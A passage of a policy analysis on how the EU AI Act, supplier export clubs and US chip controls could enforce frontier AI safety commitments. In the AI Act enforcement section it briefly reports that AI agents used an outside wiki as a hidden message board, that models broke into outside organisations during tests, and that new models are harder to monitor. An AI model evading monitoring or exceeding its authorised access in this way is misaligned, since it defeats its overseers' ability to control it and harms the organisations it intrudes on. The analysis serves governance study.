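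Under the regulation, fish caught at sea needs a catch certificate, and the government whose flag the boat flies must confirm in it that the catch was legal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also judges whether that government can be trusted to check. If the Commission has doubts, it negotiates reforms and issues a formal warning, or yellow card, which does not stop trade. If the government still doesn't act, it can get a red card, and EU countries then refuse fish caught by its boats. Sri Lanka sold the EU about €74 million of fish in 2013, received a red card the next year and was shut out from early 2015 until mid-2016.

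Thailand, one of the world's largest seafood exporters, received a yellow card in April 2015. Its main fisheries law dated from 1947, and officials had little idea where many of its boats went. That November the government issued an emergency law with heavy fines. The government required satellite trackers on larger boats, opened about thirty centres to check boats entering and leaving port, and joined a treaty on inspecting foreign fishing vessels. The Commission lifted the card in January 2019.

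Besides the EU, Thailand also faced pressure from journalists, who had exposed slavery on Thai boats, and from the US State Department, which moved the country to the bottom tier of its human trafficking report in 2014. Thailand's military rulers could also legislate by decree, without needing the approval of a parliament that boat owners could lobby. Even so, the reforms closely followed the Commission's demands, so the yellow card probably explains much of what the government did.

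Its effect on trade is harder to estimate. Disease on shrimp farms since 2012 and the loss of preferential EU tariffs at the start of 2015 had already hurt Thai seafood exports to Europe. In a 2018 study for a coalition of environmental groups, Victoria Mundy looked for signs that exporters from carded countries were redirecting fish to EU countries with weaker checks. She found some unusual shifts that deserved investigation, but couldn't explain them from trade figures. A country with a red card can still sell its fish to the United States and Japan, and the fisheries economist Rashid Sumaila argued in 2019 that the cards would be a much greater threat if those two countries used them too.

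Conduct at sea changed less than the law did. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that forced labour was still common on Thai boats, and that government inspections covering 474,334 fishery workers had found no cases. (The EU regulation doesn't formally cover labour, although the Commission raised it with Thailand.) An International Labour Organization survey published the same year found less violence and more written contracts than in 2013, but many workers still earned less than the minimum wage. Some Thai-owned trawlers escaped the new controls by switching to the flag of Djibouti and later Somalia.

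The pressure also faded once the EU lifted a card. In 2024 Thailand's lower house voted to relax parts of the fisheries law after years of complaints from the industry. The EU was willing to confront wealthy economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, which reformed their laws after receiving yellow cards. But it did not confront the most powerful one, China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet and received no card in the scheme's first fifteen years.

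### The EU's rules for frontier models

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Developers' basic duties, as summarised in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), are to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

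Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others. The risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Article 55, which the software firm INNOQ publishes in condensed form, requires these developers to:

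- evaluate the model using standardised protocols, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These are legal duties, but they are nearly as vague as a summit declaration. Developers and officials could argue for years about what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to write a code of practice that fills in the detail.

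### What signing the Code of Practice does

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU AI Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Twenty-one organisations have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer has signed, and neither has Meta. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

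Article 55 of the AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A developer that meets one gains a presumption of conformity, so regulators must start from the assumption that it has fulfilled the duties the standard covers. The Code gives signatories an accepted way to make their case, but it creates no such presumption, and the Commission may still conclude that they broke the Act.

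A developer that breaks the Code commits an offence only if it has also breached the Act, which the Commission would have to show. The broken commitment would be an obvious place to start looking. A developer that has not signed the Code must persuade the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. Meta must do this for all its duties, and xAI for those on transparency and copyright.

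Companies also had practical reasons to sign the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Code is still non-binding, but the Act now gives companies a financial reason to follow it.

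### The Code and the Seoul promises

The safety chapter covers much the same ground as the Seoul commitments, and both require a safety framework.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | The company chooses them, and they need not be numerical | The company still chooses them, but must define measurable tiers of risk and justify them to the AI Office |
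| Decision to stop | The company halts if it judges that it can't keep risk below its thresholds | The company proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable, allowing a safety margin |
| Outside testers | The company explains how they are involved, "if at all" | Required, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified tester |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
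| Audience | Mainly the public, with exceptions for secrets and dangerous details | Mainly the AI Office, which gets the framework and a report on each model; the public gets summaries where they help to manage the risk |

The company still makes the most important judgement, whether its own model is safe enough. But under the Code it has to explain its threshold to officials, who can reject the explanation and use the Act against it. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but under the Code a similar dispute would have an obvious forum. The public may learn less than it would under a faithful reading of the Seoul commitments, because most of the documents go to the AI Office.

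### Powers in force since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through the AI Office. The Commission can demand information and require access to a model so that it or experts it appoints can test the model. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

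Article 93 also provides an unusually direct way to turn a voluntary commitment into a binding one. Before ordering a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make that offer binding by decision. For example, a developer that had promised in Seoul or Paris to bring in outside testers could repeat the promise in such a dialogue. If the Commission made the promise binding, it could fine the developer for breaking it.

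*Article 101* of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, ignoring an order, refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company racing to release a valuable model might accept that cost. Losing all its European sales would hurt much more, so the power to withdraw a model from the market is probably the stronger threat.

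The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than thirty companies about copyright. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

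The summer's incidents quickly became the main test. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

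By October the AI Office had also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether the incidents had affected the EU, and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information"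 and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining the power to enforce these rules, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under them.

Staffing is one reason for the slow pace. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. In a November letter to EU leaders, campaigners argued that officials still rely heavily on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts can help, and developers' employees can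 report violations through a confidential channel. The channel may matter more, since OpenAI's staff reportedly raised concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Certifying countries

The fishing cards depend on a government's conduct, while the AI Act's rules for frontier models apply to companies. Trager and colleagues proposed a certification system that would apply the fishing approach to AI. Governments and experts would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, and auditors would then check whether each jurisdiction had suitable rules and enforced them.

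Members would write the import ban into their own trade laws. The ban would cover any goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. A government that wanted to protect its exporters would therefore have a reason to seek certification, and that reason would become stronger as more countries joined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes access to advanced chips the main incentive in a similar scheme.

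Civil aviation already ties market access to compliance in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise airline safety, and the American aviation regulator makes its own assessments against the agency's standards. If a country fails the American assessment, its airlines can't add routes to the United States. The regulator doesn't need to inspect every foreign aircraft, because it can hold the foreign government responsible.

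The aviation precedent makes the proposal look easier to enforce than it would be. An aircraft has to land at an American airport, where officials can turn it away, but a customs officer can't tell whether the engineer who designed an imported pump used an uncertified model. Import rules for fish are also easier to enforce, because a catch certificate accompanies a particular load. As companies use AI in more of their work, a ban on goods made with uncertified AI would either cover most of world trade or depend on declarations that nobody could check. A ban limited to AI models and cloud services would be far easier to enforce, though it would put less pressure on countries that don't export them.

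The proposal also leaves out military AI, on the expectation that states will resist outside oversight of their armed forces. That is realistic, but the same frontier model can be used by both an army and a bank, so a government could try to shield a careless developer by calling its work military. A certification club that started without the United States or China would also control access to a much smaller share of the AI market than the EU does of the fish market.

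### Escape routes and retaliation

Developers can avoid a condition of sale by staying out of the market that imposes it. In May 2023 Google opened its Bard chatbot to more than 180 countries but kept it out of the EU until July, and Meta's licence for Llama 4 in 2025 excluded people and companies based in the EU. Leaving permanently would be expensive for a developer with many European customers. It would also be expensive for those customers, because the most capable models have few suppliers and are much harder to replace than imports such as Thai tuna.

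The legal scholar Anu Bradford has argued that companies follow European rules worldwide when separating their European business from the rest would cost too much. Frontier AI only partly fits this pattern. A developer usually trains a model once for all markets, so better security during training protects everyone. Release is easier to separate by market, because the developer can block European users. The model can still harm Europeans if a hacker elsewhere uses it to attack a European hospital. The model could also carry out such an attack on its own if its developer loses control of it.

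Models that a company uses only internally pose a harder legal problem. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption could cover the summer's incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The duty in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives this view some support because it extends to risks that stem from a model's development. The argument is stronger if the developer was already selling the same model than if the model was a prototype.

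According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer can place a model on the market by building it into a system for its own use, and the exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Some internal use in Europe therefore seems to fall under the Act. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the Union, so a model that does research only in a Californian laboratory may remain outside the Act until release.

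The Commission could order a developer to stop distributing a model with downloadable weights, but anyone who already has the files can keep them or share them elsewhere. A foreign developer that gives its weights away may also have no European income to lose or assets to seize. Regulators can more easily reach European companies that sell services based on the model, and pressure on them might limit its commercial use, but it wouldn't stop criminals from running the model on their own computers.

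The United States is likely to retaliate if the EU punishes American developers severely. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned of "a very big price". His administration had also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. European officials hope that Trump will become more open to a global agreement now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. In the meantime, withdrawing a leading American model would put European exports of cars or medicines at risk, and those industries would lobby the Commission against it.

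WTO law is a smaller obstacle. The AI Act is easier to defend because it formally treats European and foreign developers alike. A certification system would be more vulnerable because it would restrict trade by country of origin. The closest precedent is an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that the United States had applied the ban arbitrarily, by insisting on essentially its own methods and negotiating seriously with only some of the affected countries. The United States made the system more flexible, and the Appellate Body accepted it in 2001. An AI certificate could probably survive a similar challenge if it allowed different national rules with comparable results. Trade rules also contain exceptions for national security.

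A government that lost such a case might not have to comply. It could often keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. For the EU, American tariffs are a more immediate worry than a legal challenge.

### The four questions for frontier AI

The duty in Article 55 is vague by itself, but the Code adds deadlines, documents and outside tests, and the AI Office can interpret both. A late incident report or a refusal to give access to a model would be a clear breach. The Commission would find it much harder to prove that a developer had accepted too much risk, because the Code lets developers set their own limits.

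Market access conditions give outsiders a better chance of detecting a breach than peer review or a blacklist does. The AI Office can demand internal documents, test models and hear from whistleblowers, and it can fine companies that mislead it. It needs more skilled staff to use those powers on several developers at once. Its claim to information is weakest for what happens inside American laboratories before release.

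A company that earns a lot of money in Europe will find the penalty hard to avoid. It can fight a fine in court or leave the market, but either would be costly. The rules have little effect on a developer with no European business, especially one that gives its model away. Certification would put pressure on that developer's government instead, but it needs a large group of importing countries, which doesn't yet exist.

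The Commission is more willing to enforce its rules than the American government is to submit to an international blacklist. It wrote the proposal for the Act, its officials have publicly raised the possibility of recalls, and no member state has a frontier developer comparable in size to OpenAI or Google. But it has always been easier to confront Thailand than China, and in AI the EU would be confronting the United States over products that European companies use every day. A fine for withholding information looks quite likely within the next few years, but the withdrawal of a leading model is much less likely unless a serious accident happens first.

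## Supplier agreements: compliance as a condition of export

The EU has power over AI developers because it can close its market to them. Countries that make something the rest of the world needs have similar power over their customers, because they can refuse to sell to those who reject their terms. But if only one supplier insists on strict terms, it may lose the sale to a competitor. Supplier governments have therefore formed groups whose members apply the same export conditions, and the groups for nuclear equipment and missiles still use non-binding guidelines.

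### How a guideline reaches a buyer

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group has no court or inspectors of its own, and its guidelines take effect through its members' laws.

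1. The members agree by consensus on a list of items and the conditions for supplying them. The buyer's government must promise not to use the item in a nuclear explosive, and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1992 most buyers have had to open all their nuclear activities to inspection, including those that use no imported equipment.
2. Each member writes the list into its export law. The EU copies the lists of several supplier clubs into a single regulation that binds exporters in every EU country.
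3. A company that wants to sell a listed item applies for a licence, and officials check the buyer and the intended use.
4. If a member refuses to license a sale of equipment that also has civilian uses, it tells the others, who should consult it before approving the same sale.

Exporters who evade the licence requirement can go to prison. In 2014 an American court sentenced Qiang Hu, a sales manager at the Shanghai subsidiary of an American manufacturer, to 34 months for his part in sending pressure sensors to unauthorised customers in China. Such sensors are on the group's list because centrifuges that enrich uranium use them. The group's guidelines are not binding, but Hu was prosecuted under the American law that copied them.

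The Missile Technology Control Regime works in much the same way. The G7 governments set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. They treat smaller systems and most components less strictly, and each government makes the final decision on its own exports.

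Neither club can stop a determined buyer who has other sources. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought centrifuge parts from companies in several member countries, and had others made in Malaysia, which was not a member. North Korea belongs to neither club and has sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The clubs work best when the buyer has few alternatives. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s after suppliers cut off parts, though American pressure and a shortage of money also contributed.

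### China's missile pledge

In 1990 the US Congress passed a law requiring the president to sanction foreign companies that traded in technology covered by the missile guidelines, unless he issued a waiver. The law applied even to companies whose governments had never accepted the guidelines. In June 1991 the Bush administration used it to sanction two Chinese state companies, China Great Wall Industry Corporation and China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, over transfers to Pakistan connected with the M-11 missile. The administration also held back licences for fast computers and satellites. The satellite licences mattered to Great Wall because it wanted to launch American-built satellites.

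That November, China told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that it would follow the guidelines if the United States lifted the sanctions. It confirmed the pledge in writing in February 1992, and the sanctions ended the next month. Without joining the regime, China had accepted non-binding rules that it had no part in writing, in exchange for access to American technology.

The two governments soon disagreed about what China had promised. The M-11's advertised range was just under 300 kilometres, but it could fly further with a lighter warhead. American newspapers reported new shipments to Pakistan before the end of 1992, and in August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions again. China denied breaking its word. In October 1994 it agreed not to export any missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever range the seller advertised, and the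 United States lifted the sanctions.

American intelligence agencies later concluded that Pakistan had received complete M-11s. The Clinton administration never made a formal finding of this, which would have triggered much heavier sanctions and hurt American satellite companies. In November 2000 it did find that Chinese organisations had helped the missile programmes of Pakistan and Iran, but it waived the penalties after China promised not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. In August 2002, a decade after the first pledge, China issued its own missile export regulations, with a control list close to the regime's.

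China kept the pledge only in part. Sales of complete missiles became rare, although Newsweek reported in 2014 that China had sold DF-21 missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2007, after the CIA checked that they could not carry nuclear warheads. Help with components and technology continued for much longer, and the United States was still sanctioning Chinese companies over Pakistan's missiles in 2023 and 2024. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros argues that American pressure played a significant part in narrowing China's exports. The timing supports him, since China made its main concessions when it wanted sanctions lifted or waived. But Washington also overlooked evidence when acting on it would have harmed other American interests.

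### Exceptions for India and others

India has never signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it keeps its weapons facilities closed to inspectors. An Indian nuclear test had led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and under the 1992 condition, the group's members could not sell India reactors. The Bush administration wanted closer relations with India, and in 2008 it asked the group for an exception. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several others objected, but after heavy American lobbying, the group agreed on 6 September to waive the condition for India.

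In return, India repeated its voluntary promise not to test weapons and agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection, which let inspectors see more of its nuclear programme than before. But other countries noticed that the rule was negotiable. China then built more reactors in Pakistan, which also rejects full inspection, and argued that a deal it had made before joining the group in 2004 covered them. Many members disagreed but could do nothing about it.

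Powerful members can also ignore or reinterpret the rules without the other members' agreement. Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in 2001. Nearly every other member considered this a breach, but the group imposed no penalty. In July 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat slower drones as less sensitive under the missile guidelines, which made large armed drones easier to sell. A club of AI suppliers should expect similar behaviour from whichever member it depends on most.

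### Who controls the supply of AI chips

Few companies can make the chips that train frontier models. Nvidia, in California, designs most of those sold on the open market, while Google designs its own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading designs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory the chips use. TSMC relies on Japanese equipment and chemicals and on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes machines capable of printing the finest circuits.

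The United States has the most legal power over this chain. Its export law covers American chips and many foreign products made with American technology, so it can require a licence even for a chip that never enters the country. It still needed other countries' help to control chipmaking equipment. In early 2023 it reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands. Neither country published the terms, but both then tightened their own licensing of chipmaking machines. Like most supplier agreements, this one was informal. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing group for controlling such exports, was little use because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

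The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022 and extended its licence requirements to many other countries a year later. The Biden administration issued a much broader rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, in its last week in January 2025. Close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out, and most of the world faced limits on how many chips it could import. Companies could exceed the limits if their data centres met American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. A government could double its country's allowance by aligning its export controls and security rules with Washington's. Buyers would get more technology by accepting more conditions, a bargain close to the one nuclear suppliers offer.

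Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it, complaining that it burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class.

The administration then worked mostly through individual licences and deals. In November 2025 it let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under this policy, the buyer must screen its customers and have adequate security, and the volume sent to China may not exceed half of what the seller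 ships to American customers.

These rules are precise about hardware. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The January 2026 policy covers chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory is below a set speed, so the H200 qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and does not. Before the chips go to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm their technical performance, but nobody has to test the models that the buyer will train on them.

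The US government can also cut off a particular customer through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Huawei has been on it since 2019. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments, because it believed Zhipu was helping to modernise China's armed forces. The decision had nothing to do with whether Zhipu had kept its safety commitments, and keeping them all would not have got it off the list.

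### Security conditions and safety conditions

In export conditions, "security" and "safety" mean very different things, though officials often use the words almost interchangeably when they talk about AI. Security conditions are meant to stop the wrong people from getting chips or stealing models, while safety conditions would limit what an approved buyer may build or release.

| Condition on the buyer | Problem it addresses | Status |
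|---|---|---|
| Guard the data centre and report on the chips | Theft and diversion | In the licences for G42 and Humain |
| Screen customers who use the chips remotely | Access by military or other barred users | In the January 2026 policy on sales to China |
| Use chips that can confirm their location | Smuggling | Proposed in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 |
| Let a public institute test models before release | Dangerous capabilities | Proposal |
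| Use chips that block training runs above a set size | Models nobody can control | Proposal |

One deal comes close to making compliance a condition of export. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement to follow best practice for secure and responsible AI, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments. G42 later signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. This suggests that a buyer that badly wants American chips will accept conditions on how it develops AI. But the companies didn't publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires any particular test or would ever stop a release.

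Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues go furthest towards safety conditions in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They want governments to be able to halt any training run above an agreed amount of computing, and they propose combining export controls with limits on chip production, a global register of chips and restrictions built into the hardware. One such restriction is offline licensing, in which a chip does a fixed amount of work and then stops until its owner obtains a new licence. This would address a weakness in ordinary export controls, which lose most of their effect once the goods arrive. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready and that the political will may be missing.

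Existing licences could carry a simpler condition that needs no new hardware. A supplier government could approve the next shipment only if the buyer had let a public institute test its latest model. Developers need new chips almost every year, so the supplier would have regular chances to check. Belfield proposes rewarding countries that regulate AI well with access to chips, which would put similar pressure on governments.

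### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the initiative included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026, and notes that critics find it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States.

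The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's founding text, dates from December 2025. Singapore's digital ministry described it as non-binding when Singapore signed (MDDI, 2025). In it, governments promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, including chips and frontier models. They also want to cooperate in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The closest they come to addressing model safety is to recognise that trustworthy AI systems are essential to their security. They don't define "trustworthy" or make access depend on it.

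The November declaration deals more with protection. According to a State Department release reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it describes two kinds of asset: sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both, and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The provisions in the release would let a government refuse chips to a buyer that might pass them to a hostile army, but they contain no safety condition that would give it a reason to refuse a buyer that skips safety tests.

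The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like duties, and any specific measures depend on later decisions by the signatories (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also reports that implementation is left open. The signatories are therefore at about the stage the nuclear suppliers had reached in 1975, before they published a list. But the State Department has proposed one practical tool, a system costing up to $50 million that would check shipping records and customs declarations for suspicious cargo, starting in Panama.

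The list of signatories also has gaps. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed with the United States, but the Netherlands and Taiwan did not. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* identifies the Dutch company ASML as the bottleneck in lithography, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. Both countries have ties to the wider initiative, and the EU, which includes the Netherlands, joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Even so, export conditions would need Dutch and Taiwanese government approval before they could bind ASML and TSMC.

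The politics of the initiative make safety conditions less likely. At its June summit, nearly three dozen countries promised to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). According to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". China still sees the initiative as restrictive, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the supply chain.

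### Substitutes, smuggling and better algorithms

Export conditions are weaker when the buyer can get the goods elsewhere. China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Catching up is hard without the chipmaking machines that China cannot buy from ASML. But Chinese developers have learned to use the chips they have. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware, a year after Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List.

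The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A safety condition would have no force on chips that Beijing doesn't want its companies to buy. Conditions would work much better on the Gulf states, India or Southeast Asia, at least until Huawei can export chips in quantity.

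Developers can also get around the rules by buying smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them relabelled with the name of a company that didn't exist. Smuggling on this scale helps a developer that is short of chips, but a frontier data centre is difficult to supply in secret because it needs hundreds of thousands of them, along with repairs and software support. Renting is easier, since a Chinese developer can use chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any, and export rules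 written for physical goods don't cover such arrangements well.

Better algorithms weaken any limit based on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a developer could get the results of a run of 10^26 operations with about 1.25 × 10^25, which would fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the threshold regularly, and lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. That would help, but each reduction would bring more companies under the rules, including some that do nothing unusual. Efficient algorithms also benefit the developers with the most chips, so control over chips would continue to affect who reaches the frontier first.

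### The exporter's own companies

Most frontier developers are American and train their models in the United States. Nvidia isn't exporting chips when it delivers them to a data centre in Texas, so even perfect export conditions would not restrict what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train at home. The rules of the nuclear and missile supplier groups have the same bias. The rule on inspecting all nuclear activities exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, and the missile guidelines don't cover the missiles that members build for themselves.

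American developers need export licences when they build data centres abroad. OpenAI is working with G42 on a large complex in Abu Dhabi, for example, and Washington could attach a safety condition to the chips sent there. The developer could avoid that condition by training at home and using the foreign site only to serve customers. Taiwan could in principle set conditions too, because most of the chips in American data centres are Taiwanese exports, but it relies on the United States for its defence and is very unlikely to try. The limits on chip production and hardware that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would apply to everyone, but the United States would first have to accept them for its own companies.

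China could also retaliate against tougher conditions. In October 2025 it announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. It suspended the requirements a few weeks later as part of a truce with Washington. American officials now have to consider that a new chip restriction could provoke retaliation that closes car factories in Ohio or Germany.

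### The four questions for frontier AI

The duties in American chip licences are precise enough to make a breach clear. For example, a chip must score below 21,000 and a shipment must go to the approved address. Safety conditions would need to be as precise, stating which tests a developer must pass and who runs them. The M-11 dispute suggests that governments would argue over every borderline case, but also that bargaining can make a vague first version more precise.

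*Can outsiders see a breach?* Licensing officials can see authorised sales but often miss resold chips and remote users. They would learn nothing about how a buyer tests its models unless the licence gave inspectors access. Nuclear suppliers require such access, and this is the most useful idea to borrow from them because the IAEA can inspect facilities that no supplier could enter by itself. AI has no equivalent inspectorate, although public testing institutes could do part of the job.

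The penalty for breaking a supplier's conditions is losing the next shipment, which a buyer without its own chip industry can't easily avoid. That makes supplier conditions stronger than a blacklist for countries such as the United Arab Emirates. They are much weaker against China, which has substitutes and can retaliate, and they don't apply to developers inside the United States.

The American government has repeatedly blocked chip exports on national security grounds, but it has shown little interest in blocking them because a buyer's models are unsafe. It also now has a financial reason to approve sales to China, because President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales. A serious accident abroad involving American chips might change that. More probably, Washington would ask foreign buyers to meet a safety standard only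 after imposing one on its own developers or agreeing on one with China.

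## National and state law: copying commitments into statute

The US government would find it hard to demand safety tests from foreign chip buyers while requiring none at home. At the state level, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as the companies promised to do in Seoul.

Incorporation means writing an international standard into domestic law or referring to it there. The international text remains non-binding, but a domestic regulator or prosecutor can enforce the domestic law. Bank capital rules are the best precedent because they began with a committee that has no legal power over any bank.

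### Ways of writing a standard into law

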